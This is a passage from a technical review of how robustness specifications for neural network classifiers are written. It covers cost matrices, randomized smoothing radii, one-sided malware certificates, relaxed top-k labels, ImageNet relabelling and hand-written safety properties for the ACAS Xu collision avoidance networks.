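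The robust cost also overstates the harm because it adds up the costs of all the harmful labels that might beat the true one, although a network predicts only one label per image. Under the forger's matrix, a 0 for which no change can be ruled out contributes 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 81 = 285, while the worst single misreading, as a 9, costs 81. A bank wanting to know its largest possible loss on an image would take the maximum instead of the sum.

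### A separate radius for harmful changes

Wong and Kolter's method is practical only for small networks. Xin and colleagues replace it with randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. From the counts it is possible to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change that answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p the share of noisy copies that receive a given label, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For a correctly labelled image, the usual radius is

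r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p of the true label) − Φ⁻¹(p of the runner-up)]

The cost-sensitive radius is calculated with the most common harmful label in place of the runner-up. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the noisy copies of a green light are classified as green 60% of the time, yellow 30% and red 10%. The usual radius is 0.19. If only red is harmful, the radius is 0.38, so the certificate is twice as wide without retraining.

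This still compares the true label with a harmful one, so the problem with the yellow light remains. The certificate also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because it is based on a sample of noisy copies. Xin and colleagues set the radius to zero for any image that the classifier mislabels, whereas Zhang and Evans's test can certify such an image as long as the true label outscores the harmful ones.

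The new method also includes a training objective that widens the radii for costly changes. Xin and colleagues measured perturbations by Euclidean distance and set the limit at 0.5 in most experiments. When only the change from "cat" to "dog" counted as harmful, they certified 92.4% of the CIFAR-10 cat images, compared with 58.0% for the best method that ignored costs. When every change from "cat" counted as harmful, the figures were 54.8% and 27.3%.

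In a direct comparison at a distance of 0.25, the new method and Zhang and Evans's certified similar shares of cats against "dog" (93.5% and 92.4%), but the new network labelled 80.9% of all images correctly, compared with 61.2% for the old one. Smoothing also works on ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 labels, which is far too large a problem for the older method. There Xin and colleagues certified 84% of street signs against every other label, while the best method without costs certified 70%, but their overall accuracy was lower, at 53.4% compared with 57.1%.

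Label changes that are given zero cost in training can become much more common. In the experiment that protected cats against every other label, switching from a network trained without costs to one trained with them cut the error on unperturbed cats from 40.1% to 11.1%. However, the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, and the total error on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because their matrix gives mislabelled dogs a cost of zero, and they suggest more balanced training as future work. Anyone who gives a change zero cost in training therefore has to be sure that it would be harmless even if it happened often.

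### Where the costs come from

Zhang and Evans admit that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy datasets with no obvious cost matrix for a real security application. They made up matrices to test whether the method could handle different patterns of harm, and it could. Their results provide little evidence about whether anybody could write down the right matrix for a bank.

Xin and colleagues came closer with HAM10k, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions, which they sorted into benign and malignant. They made a missed cancer ten times as costly as a false alarm. Their method certified 34.4% of the malignant lesions, compared with 21.1% for the best method without costs. But even without perturbations, the classifier recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, which is a more urgent problem than its errors on perturbed images. Its overall accuracy was 83.2%, about the same as calling every lesion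 benign.

Experts also need to check the labels. The paper's appendix names dermatofibroma, usually a harmless growth, as one of two malignant types and lists it twice, once with 1,113 images and once with 115. The larger group is presumably melanoma.

There is also no agreed ratio of costs. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an illustrative medical cost matrix in which a missed cancer costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Neither paper derives its ratio from what happens to patients. Shen and colleagues train networks to protect chosen classes but provide no certificates. Their other example is a machine that reads dollar bills, which they want to be most robust on large denominations because an attacker would prefer to target those. But a thief with a one-dollar bill wants the machine to read it as a hundred. That error is in the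 "hundred" column of a cost matrix, and extra protection for images of hundred-dollar bills covers only the "hundred" row.

*CORTEX* (2025), which describes a method for extracting readable rules from data, says that a cost matrix is tricky to write by hand and that tuning all its entries becomes computationally intractable as the number of classes grows. It instead calculates the entries from the number of samples in each class. This helps a classifier detect rare classes, but rare labels aren't necessarily dangerous.

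*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) ties costs to a specific task by weighting each navigation failure by its severity. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, using these weights cut the total cost of missed failures from 1,940 to 313. But the choice of model mattered more here than the weights, since a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a missed cost of only 72 without them.

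*CATWAY* (2026) studies a robot that can either carry out an instruction or ask a question first, and tests how much the results depend on the cost matrix. In unfamiliar settings, its method had an average cost per decision of 0.050 when an unsafe action cost 5, and 0.091 when it cost 100. A simpler rule based only on votes did almost as well at the low cost (0.059) but much worse at the high one (0.224). When the cost of asking was halved, a third method did clearly better, with 0.048 against 0.087. The best method therefore depended partly on how much a question annoys the user. Neither robot paper certifies its outputs against perturbations.

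Another way to set a cost is to find the lowest one that gives the desired result. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) trains a classifier to tell a controller which positions are unsafe. It sets the cost of labelling an unsafe position as safe at 6.92, the lowest value at which the classifier makes no such error on its 5,792 training samples. A higher cost would make the controller more cautious without removing any more of these training errors. This procedure avoids having to judge how bad a collision is, but the resulting cost depends on the training data rather than on the harm a collision would cause.

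### Malware and one-sided certificates

Many security classifiers have only two labels, so a label can change in only two ways. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) treat only one of these changes as an attack. They write that a spammer tries to make spam pass as ordinary mail and never the reverse, and they apply similar reasoning to malware and financial fraud. Their specification covers only inputs that the classifier puts in the sensitive class. The safe output set for a file flagged as malware contains only "malware", while any output is safe for a file classified as harmless.

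Dropping half of the requirement allows a very cheap proof. The classifier first applies a simple transformation φ, which can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor L. It then computes a score g(φ(x)) and flags the file if the score is positive. Pfrommer and colleagues design g to be convex, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangents. The tangent at the current input therefore limits how fast the score can fall. No perturbation smaller than

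r = g(φ(x)) / (L · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖)

can bring the score down to zero, where ‖∇g(φ(x))‖ is the steepness of g at that point, in the measure that matches the chosen distance.

For example, take a single input, no transformation, and g(x) = x² − 1. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The boundary is at x = 1, which is 2 away, so the certificate is valid but conservative. At x = 0 the score is −1 and the file passes as harmless. The tangent there is flat, but a move of 1.1 triggers an alarm. A tangent limits how far a convex score can fall but not how far it can rise, so the proof works only for the malicious label.

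The calculation takes about three milliseconds per malware file, compared with nearly two minutes for randomized smoothing. When Pfrommer and colleagues measured a perturbation by the sum of the changes to all bytes, their certified radii for malware were about 100 times those from smoothing. A radius of r in this measure covers any alteration of up to r bytes. They call the result mainly illustrative, because a malware author can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes but not what the program does. The dataset also contained only malware, and the classifier had to separate one family, Allaple.A, from the rest.

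Convexity also restricts what a classifier can learn. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex network without the transformation φ could fit the cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10 perfectly, but the one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images.

A classifier can easily obtain one-sided certificates by flagging everything. Pfrommer and colleagues note that as the alarm threshold is relaxed, the certified radii grow without limit while accuracy on the other class drops to zero. To compare methods fairly, they choose the threshold at which both classes have the same accuracy. A one-sided certificate doesn't limit false alarms, so readers also need to know the accuracy on the other class.

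Attackers can sometimes benefit from false alarms, so the claim that they never want them is also too strong. A company might gain if a rival's invoices landed in the spam folder. An attacker who makes a detector flag an essential system file may cause it to disable the computer it was meant to protect. Staff may also switch off a detector that raises frequent false alarms, which lets real malware through. These attacks may be harder because they can require access to somebody else's harmless files or messages, but they all count as safe under a one-sided specification. Zhang and Evans point out that flagging a harmless program may have a cost even without an attacker, so they expect the cost matrix for ordinary errors to differ from the one for attacks.

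The safeNLP benchmark applies a one-sided specification to text. It has two networks, which Ladner and colleagues describe as possible filters for larger language systems. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU legislation requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other deals with medical queries, where a chatbot might give harmful advice. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the network then labels as positive or negative.

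To build a specification, the proposers take a positive sentence, generate variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and draw the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers. A tool must then prove that the network labels every point in the box as positive. Negative sentences have no boxes, so the equivalent cost matrix would contain a single 1, for positive read as negative. A network that labelled everything positive would satisfy all 1,080 specifications. This doesn't affect a contest between tools, but it would matter to anyone who used the share of proved boxes to judge the filter.

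False alarms in this setting are usually mild. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), the source of the questions about machines, labels a sentence negative if it would be inappropriate or awkward to reply that the system is not human, and has a separate label for unclear cases. Its negative examples include similar questions such as "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?". Users may be irritated if a chatbot answers these by announcing that it is a machine, but the chatbot may break the law if it fails to answer when someone asks whether it is human.

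However, a certificate can guarantee a false alarm. In *NLP Verification*, the study behind the benchmark, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence lies inside the box, a proof that the network classifies the whole box as positive also proves that it misclassifies the sentence.

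## Photographs with more than one defensible label

A label change can also be harmless because both labels are right. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the example of an image that contains two classes of subject. If a satellite picture shows a road crossing a river, "highway" and "river" are both fair labels, and it hardly matters whether an attacker can switch between them. The any-label-change rule still requires one label to outscore the other on every allowed input, so a network can pass only by clearly favouring one label, even though the choice is arbitrary.

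### Certifying a set of labels

Leino and Fredrikson solve this by letting the network output a set of labels. Fᵏ(x) denotes the k labels with the highest scores on input x. In the table, x is any input within ε of x₀.

| Definition | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Local robustness | F¹(x) = F¹(x₀) |
| Top-k robustness | Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀), with k fixed in advance |
| Relaxed top-K robustness | Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) for some k no larger than K |
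| Affinity robustness | Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) for some k, and one of the listed groups of labels contains all of Fᵏ(x₀) |

In the last two rows, a single k has to work for all the allowed inputs. The paper's printed definitions allow k to vary from one allowed input to the next, but Leino and Fredrikson's proofs in the supplementary material use one fixed k. Suppose the network ranks the labels A, B, C at x₀, A, C, B at one neighbour and B, A, C at another. The first neighbour has the same top-1 set as x₀, {A}, and the second has the same top-2 set, {A, B}, but neither k = 1 nor k = 2 works for both.

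Top-k accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the k highest scores, so it never falls as k grows. Top-k robustness can fall, because it requires the same k labels to stay on top. For k = 2, this depends on the gap between second and third place, which doesn't affect ordinary local robustness. If a network ranks "highway" first on every allowed input but the runner-up changes, it passes for k = 1 and fails for k = 2, so top-2 robustness is not a weaker requirement than ordinary robustness. The relaxed version requires the top k labels to stay the same for at least one k up to K, so every image that passes the ordinary test also passes this one.

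Jia and colleagues had earlier required only that the true label stay among the top k. This requirement gets easier to meet as k grows, but Leino and Fredrikson object that nobody knows the true label of a new image once the network is in use.

For example, four labels might form two groups, highway with river and annual crop with permanent crop. If no allowed perturbation can change the difference between two scores by more than 2, the top k labels are secure when the lowest of them scores more than 2 above the next label.

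| Highway | River | Annual crop | Permanent crop | Top-1 | Top-2 | Relaxed top-2 | Affinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | pass | fail | pass: highway | pass: highway |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | fail | pass | pass: highway, river | pass: highway, river |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | fail | pass | pass: highway, annual crop | fail |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

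The first row shows why plain top-2 robustness is not a relaxation. The two relaxed definitions give different results on the third row, because "highway" and "annual crop" are secure as a pair but belong to different groups.

Leino and Fredrikson build the check into the network by adding one more output, which stands for "no answer". Let Lⱼᵢ be the fastest rate at which the difference between scores j and i can change as the input moves. For each permitted k, the network computes

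mᵏ = the smallest value of yⱼ − yᵢ − εLⱼᵢ, over every j in the top k and every i outside it.

If mᵏ is positive, no label outside the top k can overtake one inside it. Let m be the largest mᵏ among the permitted values of k. For affinity robustness, k is permitted only if some group contains the whole top-k set. The extra output gets the score

(highest ordinary score) − m,

so it wins exactly when m is negative, and the network abstains. In the third row, relaxed top-2 robustness gives m = 1 and a no-answer score of 6, which loses to 7. Under affinity robustness only k = 1 is permitted, m is −1, and the no-answer score of 8 wins.

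The check takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. Training can also reduce abstentions directly, since "no answer" is a score like any other. The weak point is the estimate of Lⱼᵢ, which Leino and Fredrikson compute by multiplying bounds for each layer. The product can be much too large, and the network then abstains on safe images.

These certificates are also stricter than necessary for a system that acts only on the top label. If a perturbation moves "annual crop" past "river" into second place, the top label is still "highway", but the certified pair has changed. The strictness makes sense if the user receives the whole set as the answer.

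### What the relaxed rules gained

Leino and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each rule and allowed changes to the images of up to 0.141 in Euclidean distance. EuroSAT consists of satellite images with ten land-use labels. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs with 100 labels, grouped into 20 "superclasses" of five.

| Dataset | Rule | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
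| EuroSAT | any label change | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | groups for highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | the same, plus a group for the two crop labels | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | any label change | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | superclasses as groups | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| TinyImageNet | any label change | 21.0% | 63.9% |
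| TinyImageNet | relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of each gain comes from looser scoring. Under a relaxed top-K rule, an image counts as correct if the true label is anywhere in the largest certified set, so 90.8% and 74.9% are not directly comparable. But the networks also improved slightly under the single-label rule. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a single-label guarantee to 5% of the images on which the standard network had abstained. About 80% of all the images it certified had a single-label guarantee, and the figure for EuroSAT was similar.

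The EuroSAT results also support the argument about images with two subjects. The standard network abstained on 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those. Many of its label sets match what is in the picture, such as "highway" and "residential buildings" for a road beside a neighbourhood.

On CIFAR-100, 78% of the images certified by the relaxed network had a set whose labels all belonged to one superclass, although the network was trained without superclass information. Some of the other sets combine seemingly unrelated labels, such as "crab, motorcycle" and "keyboard, snake", which both appear in a random sample of correctly classified images with certified sets of two or more labels.

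### Who chooses K and the groups

Relaxed top-K robustness requires choosing one number, K. Leino and Fredrikson used K = 3 for ten labels and K = 5 for 100 or more. A larger K always makes the rule easier to satisfy, and if K equals the number of labels, every image passes, because the set of all labels never changes. Like the default, this rule doesn't take into account what the labels mean, which is a serious drawback for safety because the network's outputs determine which labels are grouped together. On road signs, the rule could certify the set "50 km/h, 120 km/h".

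Affinity robustness leaves that choice to people. Its groups work much like the zeros in a cost matrix, and it is just as unclear who knows enough to write them. For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson wrote the groups themselves after looking at images that the standard network could not certify. This is a good way to find labels that are hard to tell apart, but it doesn't show that confusing them is harmless. Mistaking a river for a road may not matter to someone adding up farmland, but it would to someone planning a route for lorries.

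The EuroSAT groups are also broader than the argument behind them, which was about particular pictures with two subjects. Each label has one group, containing that label plus "highway" and "river", and the group applies to every picture with that label. A certificate may therefore allow a switch from "forest" to "highway" on any forest image, whether or not it shows a road.

The people who made CIFAR-100 sorted its class names into superclasses, putting "bus" with "bicycle" and "streetcar" with "rocket". The relaxed network's pair, "bus, streetcar", is more sensible but breaks the superclass rule because the two labels belong to different superclasses.

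### Reviewing the labels of ImageNet

The alternative to grouping labels is to list the acceptable labels for each photograph. If L is the list for one photograph, an output is safe when the highest score inside L exceeds every score outside it. The verification contest's file format already supports this condition. Most of the work is getting people to write the lists, which several teams have now done for ImageNet.

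*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), an influential early review, examined only the mistakes a large network made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. An earlier panel had already approved extra labels for these photographs, but the network still had 676 apparent mistakes. The five authors each judged all 221 answers that no earlier model had given, discussed any disagreements and then took a majority vote. They accepted 140 of these answers as correct. They then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes in detail, accepted more of them as correct and sorted the rest by type and severity.

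"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" judged that 298 of the 676 counted mistakes (44%) were correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. It rated 59.3% of the 378 real mistakes as minor and 40.7% as major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understands the labels. About 77% of the 676 were therefore either minor or not clear mistakes. The title refers to a picture labelled "dough" that the network called "bagel". In one major mistake, the network called another picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

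A "minor" mistake here is one that is hard to see, and it can still be harmful. A later review, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), corrected the label on one photograph from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, an American rattlesnake that looks almost the same. A panel might well rate that confusion as minor, but a doctor choosing an antivenom would consider it serious.

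Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators, who could consult AI models' suggestions, relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. By their counts, 57% of the images have exactly one valid label, which matches the original. The any-label-change rule, with the dataset's label as reference, identifies the correct set of safe outputs only for these images.

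The original labels often record little more than the search query used to find the picture. If such a label is wrong, the image can count towards certified accuracy only if the network gives that same wrong answer on every allowed input. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the ImageNet photographs that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object, the kind of image a builder of hard benchmarks would look for.

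Overlap between labels limits how accurate a classifier can be even when there are no clerical errors. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit on certified accuracy from the share of inputs whose label is inherently uncertain. Training cannot remove that uncertainty.

The lists of acceptable labels are judgements too. Earlier estimates of the share of ImageNet images with several labels range from 11.0% to 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues got a higher figure partly because they began by labelling every visible object. They later limited the labels to objects that a person notices at once, because the longer list depended on how hard each annotator looked. They also revised the class definitions in a shared table as they worked. In an earlier stage of the project, which covered 625 classes, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked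 annotators to recheck difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, 2026). In about half the cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. Guo found that the new annotations and an older set agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

So a specification based on these lists would depend on what a handful of annotators in Prague considered noticeable. That is probably fine for measuring accuracy, but a company that wants a safety certificate would still have to decide which of the listed objects its system must not miss.

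### When the right label changes and the prediction doesn't

The rules so far all tolerate more label changes than the default, but in some cases the label ought to change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits from MNIST so that people read a different digit, while keeping every change within the distance robustness researchers allow.

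The automatic method looks for a similar training image of another digit, shifts or rotates it slightly to line it up with the original, and changes the original to look more like it. One author also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

| Allowed change | Method | Successful alterations |
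| --- | --- | --- |
| none | untouched digits | 0% |
| each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range | automatic | 21% |
| each pixel by up to 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| each pixel by up to 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| each pixel by up to 0.4 | by hand | 88% |
| a few pixels (about 26 on average) by any amount | automatic | 55% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its prediction matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees that the network will keep classifying a 3 as a 3 even when the change has turned it into a 5.

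The any-label-change rule rewards this error. It uses the original image's label to fix one safe set for every allowed input, so it counts the correct answer "5" as a violation and the outdated answer "3" as safe. A network that read every digit exactly as the 40 people did could pass the test on at most 12% of the hand-edited digits, because at least 88% of them have a neighbour within a distance of 0.4 that it would label differently. The network that got most of the edited digits wrong has a certified accuracy of 87%. Fifty digits is a small sample, but the gap is large.

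Other robust networks had the same problem. On the digits that people relabelled after an automatic change of up to 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five networks built to resist perturbations gave it between 8% and 27%. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST's digits are clean and centred, and few have these in-between shapes. A network can therefore do well on MNIST with crude cues such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 and hardly changes when each pixel is altered slightly.

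If a perturbation turns an image of a 3 into a 5, putting both labels in one group would stop the specification from penalising the correct "5", but it would still accept the outdated "3". Defining the right safe set requires the true label of the perturbed image, which is usually unavailable.

The other remedy is a smaller ε in the input clause. This helps, but no single distance is right for every change. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with faint random noise. Both are equally far from the original in Euclidean distance, so a limit that includes the noisy copy also includes the pineapple. They prove that a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could then label any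 image by finding its nearest labelled example.

Some of this problem remains at the limits in common use, even if, as a defender of the default could fairly say, nobody should certify photographs against changes as large as 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and it labelled 74% of the images correctly. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, so some of the network's apparent failures come from marking its answers against a label that no longer fits.

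For larger photographs, the evidence comes from bigger changes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports an experiment in which people saw photographs for a fifth of a second after a robust network had been used to alter them. At a Euclidean distance of 30 from the original photograph, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. A distance of 30 is ten times what the network had been trained to resist, so the result is a concern more for future certificates with wider limits than for present ones.

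Training on digits whose true label has changed may reduce the problem. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trains on both kinds of altered image together rather than one after the other. People had to label the images for that training, because the earlier automatic method for making such images often could not identify the digit it had produced.

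## Aircraft collision avoidance: safe sets written by hand

The labels of an aircraft collision avoidance system are instructions, such as "turn left", so its designers can often say which ones would be wrong in a given situation. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, is the most studied example. Researchers have written safe output sets for its neural networks by hand, and the verification contest still uses them. Others have tested whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice avoid collisions, so the safe sets can be compared with those results.

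ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft (the ownship) once a second. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

The system originally took its advisories from a table with a score for every advisory in each of 120 million situations. The table needs more than 2 GB, which is too much for the computers already certified for aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) therefore trains neural networks to imitate it. The final design has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network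 takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft) and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The best advisory has the highest score in the table but the lowest score in the networks that other researchers have verified.

### Five forms of safe set

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks with a verification tool of the same name. Each property is a requirement on the scores in a given situation. In the table, COC is the score for "clear of conflict", and WL, WR, SL and SR are the scores for the weak and strong turns.

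| Requirement | Properties | Example | Safe output set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score stays below a limit | 1 | If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | COC ≤ 1500 |
| One advisory is not the worst | 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | COC < max(WL, WR, SL, SR) |
| Certain advisories are not the best | 3, 4, 7 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" | COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR) |
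| One advisory is the best | 5, 6, 9, 10 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | SR < min(COC, WL, WR, SL) |
| Either of two advisories is the best | 8 | If the altitudes are far apart and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | min(COC, WL) < min(WR, SL, SR) |

The four properties that demand one particular advisory have the same kind of safe set as the any-label-change rule, with the inequality reversed because the network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. But their input clauses are much wider than the neighbourhood of one recorded input. Property 6 covers every intruder that is between 12,000 and 62,000 ft away, flying in almost exactly the opposite direction and at least 40 degrees off the ownship's nose, at any speeds in the system's range. Such an intruder either will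 pass well to one side or is already behind and flying away, so "clear of conflict" is the right advice. The reference label comes from reasoning about the geometry, so it doesn't depend on a dataset or the network's own prediction being correct.

Other properties accept several advisories. Property 8 accepts two, property 7 accepts three because it rules out only the strong turns, and properties 3 and 4 accept four. A network can switch among the advisories a property accepts without violating that property.

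Properties 1 and 2 allow any of the five advisories, because they restrict the scores but not which advisory scores lowest. Suppose the scores are 20 for "clear of conflict", 25 for weak left, 10 for weak right, 30 for strong left and 15 for strong right. Both properties hold, yet the network advises a weak right turn to avoid a slow aircraft more than nine nautical miles away. Ruling out unnecessary turns would require "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score.

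Katz and colleagues proved properties 3 and 4 on all 42 networks they tried, and properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 on one network each. They proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks, but their tool ran out of time on the other four and on property 7. The tool found violations of property 2 on 35 of 36 networks and of property 8 on the only network tested. The violation of property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to fix it by retraining the network.

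### Disagreements over property 2

Katz and colleagues, however, report that the behaviour that violated property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to do so even when the intruder is distant and slow. The property did not allow for this. A violation of a handwritten safe set is therefore not necessarily dangerous, even when the people who wrote the set know the system well.

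Later researchers used property 2 without repeating the explanation for it. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that retrains a network until it satisfies its specification. The paper tests the method on 36 ACAS Xu cases, 33 of them on property 2, and describes the violations as unsafe behaviour. The method repaired 28 of the 33. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on a median of 99.5% of sampled inputs, so the repairs changed little else.

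A competing method, nRepair, satisfied the property in 29 cases, but its networks matched the originals on a median of only 87.6% of inputs. It changed the advice on about one input in eight to remove behaviour that Katz and colleagues considered acceptable. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues didn't test whether any of the repaired networks led to more collisions.

Property 2 is also easy to misread. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes it as requiring that "clear of conflict" not be the best action, and counts an output as unsafe when that advisory has the lowest score. The original requires that it not be the worst. Under the mistaken version, a network violates the property whenever it correctly advises an aircraft to ignore a slow intruder nine miles away. The mistake probably arose because "not the maximal score" means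 "not the best" in most classifiers, but here the lowest score is best, so it means "not the worst". A verification tool can't catch this error because both versions are valid specifications.

### The lookup table as the reference

Engineers can also require the networks to agree with the table they imitate, instead of writing properties. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) guarantee this agreement for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They run the network on every situation in the original table and record the ones it gets wrong in a much smaller table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't there. The networks in the best designs reproduce at least 97% of the original table. The combined system is almost a thousand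 times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

This is the any-label-change rule with the table's advisory as the reference. It avoids the gaps between hand-written properties because it covers every situation in the table, but it also treats the table's mistakes as correct. The guarantee applies only to the grid of situations in the table. Real positions and speeds usually fall between grid points, where the network could still give different advice unless the system first rounds its inputs to the grid.

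*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables without a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input, in which branches that lead to the same answers share their remaining questions. The diagrams reproduce the winning advisory exactly for every situation. Each previous advisory has its own table, which shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. This weakens the original argument for neural networks, which was that they save memory. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

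Boniol and colleagues then checked the ten properties on the tables themselves. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold for every previous advisory, and property 8 holds in the one case it covers. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail for some previous advisories. A network therefore can't match the tables and also satisfy all the properties everywhere, so Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the ground truth.

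The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Katz and colleagues checked properties 5 and 7 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", where the table satisfies both. Property 5 fails on the tables only after a right turn, and property 7 only after a weak turn. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores that the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked another version of them, perhaps whether the table advises "clear of conflict".

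The tables may also be a different version from the one the networks were trained on. Boniol and colleagues cite a standard from December 2020, while the networks date from an early prototype. The newer tables have ten values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, but the networks cover only nine. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations where the tables advise no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those where they advise one. When Julian and colleagues tested an early network against the table it was trained on, it preserved 90% to 94% of the turn advisories. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from comparing the networks with the wrong tables.

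A disagreement with the table isn't always an error either. Julian and colleagues' first large network gave different advice from the table in about 2% of situations, but in 1.5 million simulated encounters it had fewer near mid-air collisions, 1.27 per 10,000 compared with the table's 1.55. In one example encounter, a later version's networks avoided a near-collision by turning the ownship in a different direction from the table. Julian and colleagues think the networks sometimes do better because their output varies smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one to the next.

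Other disagreements were harmful. When Julian and colleagues first split the network into 45 smaller ones, near-collisions rose to 1.85 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated table. Better training lowered the rate to 1.45. A rule requiring exact agreement would not have distinguished the helpful disagreements from the harmful ones.

### Border cases in DeepSafe

In the DeepSafe study, which introduced the traffic-light example, Gopinath and colleagues looked for label changes in one of the 45 networks and asked experts about them. They started with about 2.7 million inputs whose correct advisories were known and grouped nearby inputs with the same advisory into 7,100 clusters. They then ran the Reluplex tool for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters, which are the regions mentioned earlier.

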